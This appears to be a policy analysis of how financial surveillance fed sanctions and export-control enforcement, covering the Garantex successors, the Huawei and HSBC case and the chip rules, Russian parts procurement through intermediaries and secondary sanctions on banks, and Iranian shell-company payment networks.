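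Transparency International Russia's *Crypto Laundromat* names MKAN Coin and Exved as successors alongside Grinex. Exved helps Russian importers pay foreign suppliers. The organization's researchers posed as a Hong Kong exporter, and Exved's agent gave them a wallet address for the payment. The wallet had received money from a sanctioned Garantex wallet and had processed over $112 million, according to ICIJ (2025), a network of investigative journalists. Garantex's operators had lost their domains, servers and some of their money, but they kept their knowledge of the business and their customer contacts. If they could rebuild after losing that much, they could probably have recovered from the freeze alone.

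Grinex suspended operations on 16 April 2026, after about 13 months, following a theft of $13.74 million that it blamed on Western intelligence agencies (The Hacker News, *$13.74M Hack Shuts Down Sanctioned Grinex Exchange After Intelligence Claims*, 2026). Chainalysis doubted that claim because the money did not move as it usually does after an attack by a state (ThaiCERT, *Crypto Platform Grinex Shuts Down After $13.7 Million Breach*, 2026). Whoever took the money soon converted it out of Tether's token to avoid a freeze (Roy, *Sanctioned crypto exchange Grinex suspends trading after $14M hack*). An issuer can freeze money only while it is still in the issuer's token, so it may have only minutes to identify the right address.

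In July 2025 the US enacted the GENIUS Act, its first federal law on stablecoins, which requires American issuers to be able to freeze tokens and to obey lawful orders to do so. Exchanges may offer a foreign issuer's tokens to Americans only if the issuer meets a similar condition. The law takes effect by 18 January 2027. It makes dollar stablecoins more like correspondent accounts, since anyone who wants a widely accepted dollar token must use one that a court or agency can block. The law has much less influence over A7A5, whose users do not need American customers, and none over bitcoin, which has no issuer.

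Exchanges have become more cautious too. In October 2026 KuCoin stopped serving users in Russia and Belarus, the third large exchange to announce such restrictions that month, according to The Moscow Times' *Crypto Exchange KuCoin Ends Services for Users in Russia and Belarus* (2026). HTX, an exchange under European sanctions, has instead adopted a version of Garantex's tactic. A tracing expert told ICIJ that HTX had created a dozen new central wallets within 24 hours.

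The US, the UK and the EU have responded to such tactics by widening their sanctions from single exchanges to whole networks, according to PISM's *Countering the use of crypto-assets to circumvent sanctions against Russia*, an overview by a Polish think tank. It also finds that Russian users are turning to currencies such as Monero, which conceals payment details that Bitcoin makes public. Wider sanctions may speed up that move, which would make it harder for officials to see the payments they want to block.

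## From bank records to chip restrictions: Huawei

On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of American goods and technology to Huawei, a Chinese company that was then the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment. Part of the case against Huawei came from HSBC, a British bank that had handled its payments. Unlike with Tornado Cash, where officials could see payments but had no good way to stop them, they could use what they learned from the banking network to restrict Huawei's supply of technology. The restrictions did not stop Huawei from making dollar payments, but they eventually cut off its supply of chips for its best phones.

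### Skycom and the meeting with HSBC

Skycom, a Hong Kong company, did telecoms business in Iran. Huawei called it a local business partner, but US prosecutors said it was an unofficial subsidiary that hid Huawei's Iranian business. Reuters reported in 2012 and 2013 that Skycom had offered Iran's largest mobile operator at least €1.3 million worth of embargoed Hewlett-Packard computers. It also found that Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer and its founder's daughter, had sat on Skycom's board until April 2009.

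HSBC held accounts for Huawei, Skycom and Canicula, the company to which Huawei said it had sold Skycom in 2007. According to Reuters' *HSBC probe helped lead to U.S. charges against Huawei CFO*, HSBC staff grouped the Skycom and Canicula accounts under the name "Huawei Mastergroup". After the press stories, HSBC asked Huawei to close both accounts. In August 2013 an HSBC executive met Meng, who later supplied a slide presentation stating that Huawei had sold its Skycom shares. HSBC kept Huawei as a customer, and so did Standard Chartered, another British bank, according to senior bankers' testimony reported in MLex's *HSBC, StanChart kept Huawei as client after it denied Iran reports*.

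HSBC was well placed to check Meng's story. Prosecutors say HSBC and other banks cleared more than $100 million of Skycom-related payments through the United States. In the example of the payment from Brussels to London, HSBC would have been both Bank A, which knew the customer, and Bank C, which handled the dollars. Yet HSBC seems to have looked closely at its own records only after newspaper stories prompted it to.

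### How the records reached prosecutors

In 2012 HSBC paid $1.92 billion for failing to stop money laundering and sanctions violations. Prosecutors agreed to defer criminal charges for five years if HSBC improved its controls and cooperated with their investigations. In late 2016, with those charges still pending, the bank began an internal review of Huawei. Its investigators conducted more than 100 interviews, reviewed over 292,000 emails and analysed years of transactions. HSBC gave at least four presentations to the Justice Department between February and July 2017, and a court dismissed the charges against the bank that December.

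The strongest evidence from the accounts concerned the supposed sale of Skycom. Huawei had lent Canicula about €14 million to buy the company, in a deal that closed only in December 2009. A year later, Canicula repaid Huawei with money from Skycom. Huawei had therefore financed the purchase of its own subsidiary, which then covered the cost. When HSBC closed Skycom's account, the remaining money went to Huawei. Someone who could see all three companies' accounts could work this out, which an outside analyst could hardly have done from a single payment.

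Payment monitoring may also have played a part earlier. HSBC's 2012 agreement required it to accept an outside monitor. According to a single unnamed source in Bloomberg News' *HSBC Monitor Flagged Payments Linking Huawei With Iran* (2018), the monitor told prosecutors about suspicious transactions linking Huawei with Iran. The source did not establish when this happened, so the warning might have helped start the investigation, if it came in 2014, or only added to it, if it came in 2017.

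Investigators had several other sources. Freifeld (2019), in *Long before Trump's trade war, Huawei's activities were secretly tracked*, reports that the press stories prompted the US investigations, and that officials gathered further evidence from executives' devices at airports:

- In early 2014, at New York's Kennedy airport, officials found talking points on one of Meng's devices that described the relationship with Skycom as normal business cooperation.
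- That September in Boston, they found a document on a laptop belonging to an assistant to the finance chief of ZTE, a smaller Chinese rival. It described how a company code-named "F7" used a front company for contracts in sanctioned countries. People familiar with the investigations said that F7 was Huawei.

The US government also had at least one informant. Parham Baheshti, who had worked for an Iranian internet company, testified that he gave the government information about his dealings with Huawei (Neumeister, 2026, *Racketeering conspiracy trial against Chinese tech giant Huawei begins in New York*).

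HSBC's evidence affected which crimes prosecutors charged. Prosecutors in Washington were pursuing a conventional export case, but most proof that American goods had reached Iran was presumably outside US jurisdiction. Legal experts told Freifeld that bank fraud offered a faster route to an indictment, a longer time limit for bringing charges and a better chance of extradition. In August 2017 the Justice Department gave the lead to prosecutors in Brooklyn, who were investigating possible bank fraud.

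### Two accounts of who was deceived

Canada arrested Meng at Vancouver airport on 1 December 2018 at the request of the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice's 13-count *Superseding Indictment U.S. v. Huawei Technologies Co., Ltd* (2019), dated 24 January, accused Huawei of bank fraud, wire fraud and sanctions violations, among other crimes. In February 2020 the department replaced it with a 16-count version that added a charge of conspiracy to steal trade secrets.

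In a letter reported by the South China Morning Post, Huawei's lawyers argued that prosecutors had overlooked HSBC's continuing misconduct in return for help against Huawei. HSBC replied that the Justice Department had found the bank met all its obligations. The bank also says it handed over information about Huawei only in response to formal legal demands.

At the trial in late 2026, Huawei's lawyers also used documents to argue that the banks had known about its business in Iran, according to Law360's *Huawei's Iran Dealings Were No Secret To Banks, Jury Hears*. The name "Huawei Mastergroup" gives that argument some support. But the banks could have known that the companies had once belonged together without knowing that one still controlled the others, which Meng had denied.

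HSBC had an interest in blaming its customer. Meng also had a reason to admit that she had misled the banks, because the admission was part of a 2021 agreement under which the US later dropped her case. A former FBI agent read that admission to the jury (MLex, *US jury hears Huawei finance chief's bank fraud admission at company's trial*). Neither incentive explains the circular loan. An engineer whom Skycom formally employed also testified that he had really worked for Huawei (Law360, *Skycom Engineer Says Huawei Was His Real Boss In Iran*).

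On 24 November 2026 the jury convicted Huawei and three subsidiaries on 10 of 12 counts, including bank fraud and sanctions violations, and acquitted them of racketeering conspiracy and conspiracy to obstruct justice. Huawei plans to appeal and could have to pay billions of dollars (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*). The judge has set sentencing for 14 September 2027 (The Jerusalem Post, *Chinese tech giant Huawei convicted in US over Iran sanctions, espionage, fraud*).

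### Why the Commerce Department listed Huawei

The Commerce Department added Huawei to its Entity List nearly four months after the 2019 indictment and more than seven years before the verdict. Officials from several departments sit on a committee that can add a company by majority vote if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests. Removing a company takes a unanimous vote.

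The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, based its published reasons for restricting Huawei on the indictment. Its *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cites the alleged supply of American goods, technology and banking services to Iran without a licence, and an alleged conspiracy to obstruct OFAC by deceit. The notice does not mention HSBC or the bank fraud charges. But the banking services that Huawei allegedly exported to Iran would have included clearing dollar payments, so bank records were probably central to that allegation.

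The later verdict supports most of these reasons. The main exception is the bureau's allegation, repeated from the indictment, that Huawei had used deception and obstruction to avoid detection by US law enforcement. The jury acquitted Huawei of conspiracy to obstruct justice, the closest criminal charge.

The table grades each link in the chain, from (a) for an official or signed account to (c) for inference only.

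| Link | Date | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng gives HSBC a false account of Skycom | 2013 | The slides, Meng's later admission | (a) |
| HSBC's monitor alerts prosecutors | Unknown | One unnamed source | (c), with some support |
| HSBC gives prosecutors its findings | 2017 | HSBC's public statement, documents seen by Reuters | (a) |
| Prosecutors use bank information in the indictment | January 2019 | Charges about statements to banks and payments they cleared | (a) |
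| Commerce uses the indictment to list Huawei | May 2019 | Commerce's published notice | (a) |
| Bank information guides the rules on foreign-made chips | 2020 | Nothing public | (c) at most |

The chain from HSBC to the Entity List is among the best documented in any of these cases, but it is much less clear that Commerce needed HSBC's information. The bureau introduced the indictment with the words "to illustrate", so it may have had other reasons for the listing. American officials had long worried that China could use Huawei's equipment for spying, and the US and China were in a trade war. The day before the listing took effect, President Donald Trump signed an order that allowed the government to ban foreign telecoms equipment it considered a security risk. The listing notice, however, did not mention spying, 5G networks or competition in chips.

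ZTE's case suggests that Commerce could have acted against Huawei without bank records. Commerce had listed ZTE in March 2016 over sales to Iran, and the key evidence then was the document from the laptop in Boston. HSBC's information supplied a large part of the official justification for acting against Huawei and probably helped bring about Meng's arrest, but it may have influenced the timing of Commerce's action more than the decision to act.

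Commerce also listed 68 Huawei affiliates in 26 countries and territories because it expected Huawei to use them to get around the restrictions. Commerce could therefore list some of Huawei's potential substitutes in advance, whereas OFAC could not list Garantex's replacement, Grinex, until it appeared.

### How the US stopped chips made in Taiwan

After the 2019 listing, companies needed a licence to supply Huawei with any item already covered by US export law, and Commerce would normally refuse one. Within days, its Bureau of Industry and Security (2019) eased the restriction with a temporary general licence, mainly to keep existing networks and phones running. The listing also hurt Huawei's phone sales abroad, because its new models could no longer come with Google's apps.

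But Huawei could still get its most important chips. HiSilicon, one of the listed affiliates, designed them in China, and TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker, made them in Taiwan. The chips never entered the United States and might contain too little American content to need a licence.

Commerce closed this route on 15 May 2020 by extending the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, an item made abroad can come under US export law because of the American technology used to produce it, even if it contains no American parts. For a HiSilicon chip the new version worked as follows:

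1. HiSilicon's engineers designed the chip with specialised software. A modern phone processor has billions of transistors, far too many to arrange by hand, and American companies dominated the market for the software. If Huawei produced a design with the specified American software, the design itself came under US law.
2. TSMC then manufactured the chip. Its factories used American machines to deposit, etch and inspect layers of material. If TSMC made a Huawei design with the specified equipment, the finished chip came under US law too.
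3. Since TSMC knew that the chip was for Huawei, it needed an American licence to deliver it.
4. Commerce could refuse the licence. If TSMC delivered the chip anyway, it risked penalties and the loss of American machines, spare parts and maintenance, which it needed to serve all its other customers.

The threat in the last step resembles secondary sanctions, under which a foreign bank gives up a customer to keep its access to dollars. To keep its access to American equipment, TSMC stopped taking orders from Huawei, one of its largest customers, and planned no deliveries to it after mid-September 2020.

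The May rule applied to chips that Huawei had designed, so Huawei could still buy ready-made ones from another company. On 17 August Commerce extended the rule to other companies' chips if they used the specified American technology and were for Huawei or its products.

To make this work, officials had to know which steps in chipmaking depended on American suppliers and whether anyone else could replace those suppliers. Equipment makers, chip engineers and past export licence applications were better sources for this than bank records. Bank records might have shown that HiSilicon paid TSMC and that TSMC paid American equipment makers, but not whether a Japanese machine could do the same job. A
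 small software licence fee could also hide a dependence that would take years to end, just as the value of Rusal's soda sales was a poor measure of their importance to palladium production.

The Commerce Department seems to have learned partly from how Huawei adapted. The first chip rule came a year after the listing, and the second only three months after that. Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, said in May 2020 that Huawei had been undermining the earlier restrictions by developing its own products, but still relied on American technology to do so. Here too, the effects of one restriction helped officials design the next, but they could learn about those effects by watching the chip industry, without access to payments.

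### Huawei's fall and recovery

Huawei had built up supplies before the chip rules. According to its annual report, its inventories were worth 167 billion yuan at the end of 2019, up 73% from a year earlier. The first chip rule also gave manufacturers 120 days to deliver chips they had already begun to make. Spiegelberger had recommended a grace period in Rusal's case to protect foreign customers. In Huawei's case, the delay protected suppliers but also gave Huawei more time to stockpile.

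Huawei's stock of chips could not replace a continuing supply. The company sold about 240 million phones in 2019, and industry estimates put its sales at roughly 190 million in 2020 and 35 million in 2021. Its total revenue fell 29%, from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021. Revenue from phones and other consumer products halved, while revenue from telecoms operators fell only 7%.

That difference is good evidence that the chip restrictions did much of the damage, since phones need a large, steady supply of advanced chips. The 2021 total excludes phones from Honor, the cheaper brand that Huawei sold in November 2020. But Huawei sold Honor because it could not get the parts to keep making phones on that scale, so the sale was largely another effect of the restrictions.

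In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with an advanced processor made in China by SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC used a manufacturing process a generation behind the one TSMC had used for Huawei's flagship chip in 2020. The restrictions therefore left Huawei without a comparable new processor for about three years, and with an older manufacturing process after that. Huawei's revenue recovered to 862 billion yuan in 2024, 3% below its peak.

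By November 2026 Huawei had become an important Chinese alternative to Nvidia, the American company that leads the market for AI chips (Frank, 2026, *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*). Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, called Huawei's growth under sanctions remarkable (Ganglani, 2026, *Huawei convicted on 10 counts in U.S. trial*). Huawei might have grown much larger with continued access to TSMC, so its recovery does not prove that the restrictions failed. The restrictions also gave Huawei and the Chinese government a strong reason to pay for domestic chips that would otherwise have been hard to justify commercially.

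Huawei may also have obtained some foreign chips through another buyer. In October 2024 TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study them, found a component made by TSMC in one of Huawei's AI processors. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching component. Sophgo denied any connection with Huawei, but Commerce added it to the Entity List in January 2025. Bank records could be more useful against stand-in buyers, which also undermine export controls on goods for Russia's weapons. The records might show who was really paying for an order, much as HSBC's records showed who had financed the sale of Skycom.

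## Payments and parts for Russia's war production, 2022 to 2026

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western countries banned exports of goods that had made up 36% of Russia's prewar imports by value, according to *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025). The bans covered many ordinary electronic parts that Russian factories also put into missiles and drones. Russian buyers could still get some of these parts through companies in places such as Hong Kong and Turkey, which ordered the parts and forwarded them.

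The US government used the banking system against this trade in two ways. From June 2022 it asked American banks to report payments that might be for banned goods, and it used some of the reports to restrict individual companies. From December 2023 it threatened to cut off foreign banks that served Russia's arms industry. Many of those banks then searched their own customers and dropped the risky ones. The threat required much less surveillance by the US than restricting individual companies did, and it may well have had the larger effect on trade.

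### What a bank can see of a microchip order

A bank can screen for most sanctioned parties by matching names. Export controls are harder to apply because they also depend on the product and its use, which a payment message seldom describes in detail. Customs records describe the product, but they don't show where the buyer's money came from.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) worked with the EU, Japan and the UK to list the goods that Russia wanted for its weapons. By July 2024 this Common High Priority List had 50 entries, according to BIS (2024). Each entry is a six-digit code that customs services around the world use to classify goods, so anyone with trade records can search them for shipments of the listed goods. The codes are broad enough that the same one can cover a chip for a washing machine and a chip for a missile.

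FinCEN and BIS sent banks a joint alert on 28 June 2022 and a supplement in May 2023. These described warning signs and gave banks a key term, "FIN-2022-RUSSIABIS", to include in any suspicious activity report about possible Russian evasion. BIS's analysts could use the term to pick out the relevant reports from the millions FinCEN receives. In November 2023 FinCEN and BIS added another term for evasion unrelated to Russia.

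FinCEN's *Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data* analyses the first 333 reports, filed by 12 July 2023, which describe almost $1 billion in suspicious activity. That total includes attempted payments and updates to earlier reports, so it does not reliably measure the value of the goods that reached Russia.

In one of FinCEN's examples, an American maker of parts for fluid transfer systems received payments from Russia until October 2022, then began to receive them from a company in Central Asia. A bank could notice the change of customer but couldn't see where the parts went, and the new customer might have been genuine. An investigator could check customs records to see whether the Central Asian company had shipped similar parts to Russia. The payment and customs records together would be much stronger evidence than either alone. FinCEN says that combining bank reports with BIS's "enforcement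 data" directly enabled enforcement actions, though it doesn't specify whether that data included customs records.

Banks and other deposit-takers in the US filed 96% of the reports, so the reports best show the American end of the trade. They contain 976 references to people and companies with American addresses, compared with 322 for Russia and 256 for mainland China and Hong Kong. If a chip is resold several times between Shenzhen and Moscow, and each buyer pays in yuan, American banks may never see a payment for it.

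### From reports to listings and letters

Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement at the Commerce Department, said in the press release accompanying FinCEN's analysis that his staff had used some of these reports to put parties on the Entity List. This is grade (a) evidence that the reports led to denial in general, but the evidence linking them to any particular listing is weaker because neither Axelrod nor FinCEN named a company.

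By December 2024, BIS's analysts had reviewed more than 1,400 reports with one of the key terms and acted on more than 160, according to *Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement Matthew S. Axelrod Delivers Remarks* (Axelrod, 2024). Acting on a report meant sending agents a new lead, advancing an existing case or preparing a proposal for the Entity List. Axelrod did not give separate figures. Over three years, his staff's nominations had put more than 900 parties from Russia, China, Iran and elsewhere on the list. Bank reports might have contributed to few or many of those nominations, since one report can expose a whole network.

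BIS had about 40 analysts, and American companies made more than 32 million exports a year of goods with both civilian and military uses, so even a modest number of good tips would have been valuable. Most of the reports were less useful, for reasons Axelrod gave in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS 'Asking More' of Banking Export Compliance Teams, Senior Official Says* (2024). BIS had been unable to use many reports about "purely foreign" transactions, and it could generally do nothing with activity more than five years old. Some banks had also failed to show where their suspicions came from. Purely foreign transactions make up much of the trade through intermediaries, so BIS could read about such a payment and still lack a clear connection to the US on which to act.

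BIS also sent warnings to companies that might supply Russia by mistake, and for some of these it had no need of bank data.

| Measure | Where BIS says the information came from | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Bank reports, in some cases | A licence to send controlled goods to the listed party |
| Supplier-list letter | Commercial trade data, for the lists sent from March 2024 | Checking deals with the named companies for warning signs |
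| Project Guardian request | Industry, news, other open sources and government data | Watching for a named buyer or product, holding the order and contacting BIS |
| Red-flag letter | The same mix of sources | Resolving a suspicion about a named customer before filling its order |
| "Is informed" letter | Not specified | Applying for a licence for the deals it describes |

The supplier lists are good evidence that officials could find many intermediaries without seeing any payments. The Trade Integrity Project, a British initiative, uses public trade data to compile and publish a list of companies that have shipped priority goods to Russia. Bank reports would have added the most information where trade data was missing or false, or where investigators wanted to know who was behind an intermediary.

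An intermediary can also register a new company soon after BIS lists the old one. BIS responded by adding 16 addresses in Hong Kong and Turkey to the Entity List. Hundreds of shell companies at those addresses had diverted more than $130 million in priority goods to Russia, according to Axelrod. The restrictions now apply to any new company at a listed address, even if no one has investigated it. Its owner can avoid them by renting an office elsewhere, but that takes more work than registering another company.

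Axelrod measured success mostly by effort. For example, the share of BIS's cases that involved a priority technology, user or use rose from 70% to more than 85% in a year. This suggests that agents were working on more important cases, but not that fewer chips were reaching Russian factories.

BIS's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions* (October 2024) recommends that banks compare their customers, and sometimes their customers' customers, with lists of companies that have shipped priority goods to Russia. US export law already barred anyone from financing goods it covers if they knew of a violation, and a bank that ignores strong warning signs may count as knowing. Paul Weiss' *Commerce's BIS Issues Guidance to Financial Institutions on Export Control Compliance* describes the guidance as apparently the first formal indication that BIS could act directly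 against banks, including foreign ones.

The guidance also describes a way to stop payments without listing anyone. After a bank files a suspicious activity report, BIS may send it information that establishes a violation. The bank then has the "knowledge" that makes further financing illegal, and BIS expects it to stop, if necessary by dropping the customer. This is one of the closest links between watching transactions and stopping them in the seven cases. Outsiders would be unlikely to notice, because the reports are confidential and the customer's name need not appear on a public list.

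### The December 2023 order

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14114 on 22 December 2023. It lets OFAC penalise a foreign bank for a significant transaction involving Russia's military-industrial base, whether the bank acted "knowingly or unknowingly", according to Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024). National Law Review's *New Russia Sanctions Intensify Pressure on Banks Worldwide* (2023) says the bank could lose its US correspondent accounts or have its property blocked.

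The order came with a list of about 1,200 Russian people and companies in sectors such as technology, aerospace and construction, according to Koning (2024). At first, foreign banks could still serve Russians who were under other American sanctions. In June 2024 OFAC widened the threat to cover everyone it had blocked under its main Russian sanctions order.

A bank could fairly easily screen its payments for 1,200 names. But OFAC could also punish it for an unwitting mistake, so it had good reason to look for intermediaries that were not on the list. It was better placed than the US to find them, because it had its customers' ownership papers, invoices and full account histories.

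Banks began restricting their Russian business within weeks of Biden's sanctions order. At least two Chinese banks ordered audits of theirs, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Ukrinform's *Chinese banks tighten restrictions on Russia after Biden's sanctions order*. The banks planned to stop serving Russia's arms industry in any currency and to check non-Russian customers who did business in Russia. Turkish banks halted all transactions with Russia for a month, according to *The first round of U.S. secondary sanctions on Russia is working*. Cleary Gottlieb's *Impact of Recent US Secondary Sanctions Authority* also mentions delays and refusals in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Central Asia.

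These foreign banks did not have to tell the US what they found, and could close an account without filing a report with FinCEN. When an American bank reports a suspicious payment, officials can use the report to choose the next target. Under the December order, foreign banks could refuse payments without US officials learning what they had found.

### Did less reach Russia?

Turkish exports to Russia were 39% lower in January 2024 than a year earlier, according to Reuters figures quoted in *The first round of U.S. secondary sanctions on Russia is working*. In June, Koning found that they were still trending down. China's trade with Russia also fell sharply after the order but began to recover in the second half of 2024, according to GIS Reports' *Secondary sanctions may imperil U.S. financial leadership*.

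These are before-and-after comparisons of whole countries' trade, so other causes could explain part of the change. By January 2023 Turkish companies had already taken over some of the business that Western suppliers had abandoned, so comparisons with that month may overstate the order's effect. A better test would compare customers of banks that had a lot to lose in the US with customers of banks that had little to lose there, before and after the order.

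The evidence for the UAE is thinner. bne IntelliNews' *US claims sanctions success* (2024) reported that in February 2024 the US Treasury cited data showing that the threat had significantly affected Russia's financial flows with Turkey, the UAE and Kazakhstan. The Treasury had an interest in saying so, but B1's *Law Messenger*, written for businesses in Russia, also gives the order as one reason for their growing trouble with foreign banks. The economist Elina Ribakova told a US congressional commission that the threat had significantly hindered payments and even trade between Russia and China, although their trade was booming overall (Ribakova, 2025).

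The most careful estimates concern other measures. Jiao studied the removal of Russian banks from SWIFT, which began in 2022. After the first round, exports to Russia fell by 53.1% from the US and 24.0% from the EU, but by only 4.59% from China. Disconnecting Russian banks seems to have reduced Russia's purchases from China only slightly. Threatening China's banks apparently reduced them more, at least for several months, but the figures for the two measures come from different periods and methods.

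Egorov and colleagues estimated the effect of the export bans by combining records of the bans with Russian customs data and comparing imports that had come under a ban with those that had not, before and after the invasion. Imports of banned goods from the countries that banned them fell by 55%. Most of this drop probably came from Western companies obeying their own governments, which required no payment surveillance or threats to foreign banks. The figure doesn't measure how much less Russia received in total, since a factory might replace a German part with a Chinese one.

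Fear of future sanctions seems to have reduced trade too. *Risk of Sanctions*, a working paper from the SAFE institute in Frankfurt, finds that trade in many goods declined months before they were sanctioned. It also finds a decline in goods that were never sanctioned but that traders might have expected to be next. This supports the idea that a general threat can deter people whom no official has identified. The estimate of 55% may therefore understate the full effect of the sanctions, because the unbanned imports in the comparison may have included goods of this kind, and those imports were falling too.

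### Naming companies or frightening banks?

What happened in early 2024 fits the view that the order's general threat reduced trade more than the listings did. If the listings had mattered more, trade should have fallen mainly at the named companies, soon after BIS or OFAC named them. A response to the threat should have come soon after the order and across many banks, including in business that nobody had flagged. Turkish banks stopped lawful payments along with suspicious ones, and Chinese banks refused business in yuan, which US authorities could hardly have seen through New York.

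Arithmetic shows why a bank might react so strongly. Suppose it earns a profit *f* from Russian customers, would lose *L* if OFAC cut it off, and puts the chance of that at *p*. It should drop the customers if *p* × *L* is greater than *f*. The figures below are invented, and *f* is $1 million in each case.

| Bank | Value of its access to the US (*L*) | Chance of punishment that makes it drop Russian customers (*p*) |
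|---|---|---|
| Large international bank | $1 billion | Above 0.1% |
| Medium-sized bank | $10 million | Above 10% |
| Small border bank | $500,000 | None is high enough |

The large bank will give up its Russian customers even if it thinks US officials almost never find out about such payments, while the small bank will keep them even if it is certain to lose its American accounts. Better surveillance has the most effect on the medium-sized bank, which might ignore a 5% chance of punishment but not a 15% chance.

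The chance of punishment also depends on whether the US is willing to act. Edward Fishman, a former US official, pointed out in Deccan Herald's *Why haven't sanctions stopped Russia* that many companies had defied such threats, and asked whether the US wanted to strain its relations with China or the UAE. Sanctions on a major Chinese bank would leave many American companies unable to pay their suppliers. A large Chinese bank could reasonably think it was very unlikely to be punished and still decide against the risk because it had too much to lose.

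OFAC rarely used the power. After it widened the threat in June 2024, a lawyer quoted in Global Trade Review's *US fires secondary sanctions warning to trade banks* said the real test would be whether OFAC designated any foreign banks, which it had not yet done. In January 2025 OFAC listed Keremet Bank in Kyrgyzstan, which it accused of helping a Russian defence bank evade sanctions. By then many banks had been refusing Russian payments for a year.

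The strongest alternative to the view that surveillance made the American sanctions effective is that the US mainly needed a list of Russian arms companies, which it could have compiled largely from company registers and procurement records, and control over something that foreign banks valued. On this account, it didn't need to know which of a Turkish bank's customers were buying chips for Russia.

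Surveillance may still have helped in ways that don't appear in the public evidence. Senior US officials warned foreign financial firms in person and may have mentioned particular customers. A bank that hears a customer's name from the Treasury is likely to conclude that the Treasury can see a great deal. Banks' belief in American surveillance may have mattered as much as the surveillance itself, but that belief would probably fade if officials never showed that they knew anything.

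### Smaller banks, agents and netting

China's larger banks stopped accepting yuan payments from Russian companies in April 2024, according to GIS Reports. In May a growing number of those companies began making arrangements with smaller Chinese banks. This shift would be expected, since a regional bank with few American dealings has little to lose if they are cut off. It may also have fewer staff and less experience in checking its customers.

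Other importers hired payment agents. The Russian importer pays an agent, and a company connected to the agent pays the Chinese supplier from, for example, Hong Kong. The supplier's bank sees an ordinary payment from Hong Kong. Exved, one of Garantex's successors, offers a similar service. These payments evade both the bank's checks and American surveillance unless someone connects the agent to Russia.

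With netting, most of the money doesn't have to cross a border. Suppose a Chinese power company owes a Russian coal exporter 10 million yuan, while a Russian importer owes a Chinese electronics supplier 9 million. An agent can have the power company pay 9 million yuan to the electronics supplier inside China, and the Russian importer pay the same value in roubles to the coal exporter inside Russia. Only the remaining 1 million yuan has to move between the two countries. A bank in Shanghai would see one Chinese company paying another, and a bank in New York would have no record of either domestic payment.

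Agents and suppliers pass on the cost of these methods in higher prices. The mark-ups can make the sanctions look weaker than they are, because trade statistics usually record value. If the value of Russia's chip imports fell by 20% while prices rose by 25%, the quantity would have fallen by 36%. Higher prices also hurt Russia even when every order arrives, because the same military budget buys fewer parts. But they reward intermediaries for taking the risk, which helps keep the trade going.

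*To Comply or Not to Comply*, a study of supply chains in neutral countries, finds that local firms increased their exports of sanctioned goods to Russia, while firms headquartered in the sanctioning countries cut theirs. Firms that sold more to the sanctioning countries were also more likely to comply. As with the banks in the example, the exporters with the most to lose seem to be the most cautious.

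### American and European policy since 2025

President Donald Trump imposed no new sanctions on Russia in his first six months back in office, while he tried to negotiate peace, according to Gibson Dunn's *International Trade 2025 Year-End Update* (2026). In August 2025 the White House announced "secondary tariffs" on India for buying Russian oil, which raised duties on Indian goods generally rather than targeting the companies that bought the oil. This required even less surveillance than the threat to banks, since ordinary trade statistics show which countries import Russian oil. It also hurt many exporters who had nothing to do with Russia. In early February 2026 Trump said that the US had agreed to reduce the tariffs and that India would stop buying the oil.

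In October 2025 OFAC blocked Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil producers. Western governments had avoided this for years because they feared its effect on oil markets and on allies that needed the fuel. OFAC gave other companies until 21 November to wind down their business with the two. It also put pressure on foreign banks by warning that they could be penalized for significant transactions for either company, according to FREE Policy Briefs. The authority in Biden's order of December 2023 was still in place in February 2026, according to Gibson Dunn, and Trump could extend it to banks that handle payments for Russian oil more generally. He could also revoke most of the American measures against Russia by signing another order.

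The EU officially objects when the US applies its sanctions to European companies, as it did over Iran in 2018. But KSE (2025), a paper from the Kyiv School of Economics, says it is fairly likely that the EU has sometimes quietly welcomed American secondary sanctions. The EU has since moved some way towards the American approach. In July 2025 it banned transactions with two small Chinese banks near the Russian border, which it accused of helping Russia get around sanctions. Banks of this size are among the hardest to deter with a general threat, so the EU had to identify and name them.

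In October 2026 FinCEN proposed its rule against the next target, the payments network A7. A7 had grown partly because cautious banks would no longer make foreign payments for some companies, which used A7 to arrange them instead.

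## Iran's shell companies and US correspondent accounts, 2024 to 2026

FinCEN proposed its rule against A7 as part of a campaign against Iran. The American law firm Ballard Spahr reports that FinCEN and OFAC acted together against A7 on 1 October 2026 under Operation Economic Outcast, which the Treasury had launched in August to cut off Iran's remaining foreign income. A7's network was apparently useful to Iran as well as to Russian companies.

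American sanctions bar Iranian banks from holding dollar accounts in the US, but Iran still receives and spends dollars through shell companies in other countries. Using banks' reports, FinCEN estimated that these networks moved about $9 billion in 2024 and $14.7 billion from January 2025 to August 2026. The monthly rates are almost equal, although OFAC listed dozens of the companies during the second period. Iran may have replaced the companies it lost, but the figures are too rough to prove it.

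### How oil money reaches Dubai

Exchange houses in Iran, which change currency and send money for customers, use companies abroad to make and receive payments for sanctioned Iranians. The foreign company's name appears on the payment, and Iran's does not. FinCEN's *Iranian Shadow Banking*, published in October 2025, describes how the money usually moves:

1. Someone buys Iranian oil, most of which goes to small independent refineries in China. One refinery, Shandong Shengxing, sent more than $800 million between March 2020 and January 2023 to a front company that sold Iranian oil.
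2. A shell company registered in Hong Kong collects oil money in an account at a bank in mainland China.
3. The Hong Kong company sends dollars to another shell company, usually in Dubai, the commercial centre of the United Arab Emirates (UAE).
4. Some shell companies also pay firms in places such as Oman and Qatar, which FinCEN suspects of buying controlled technology for Iran. Those firms then pay electronics suppliers.

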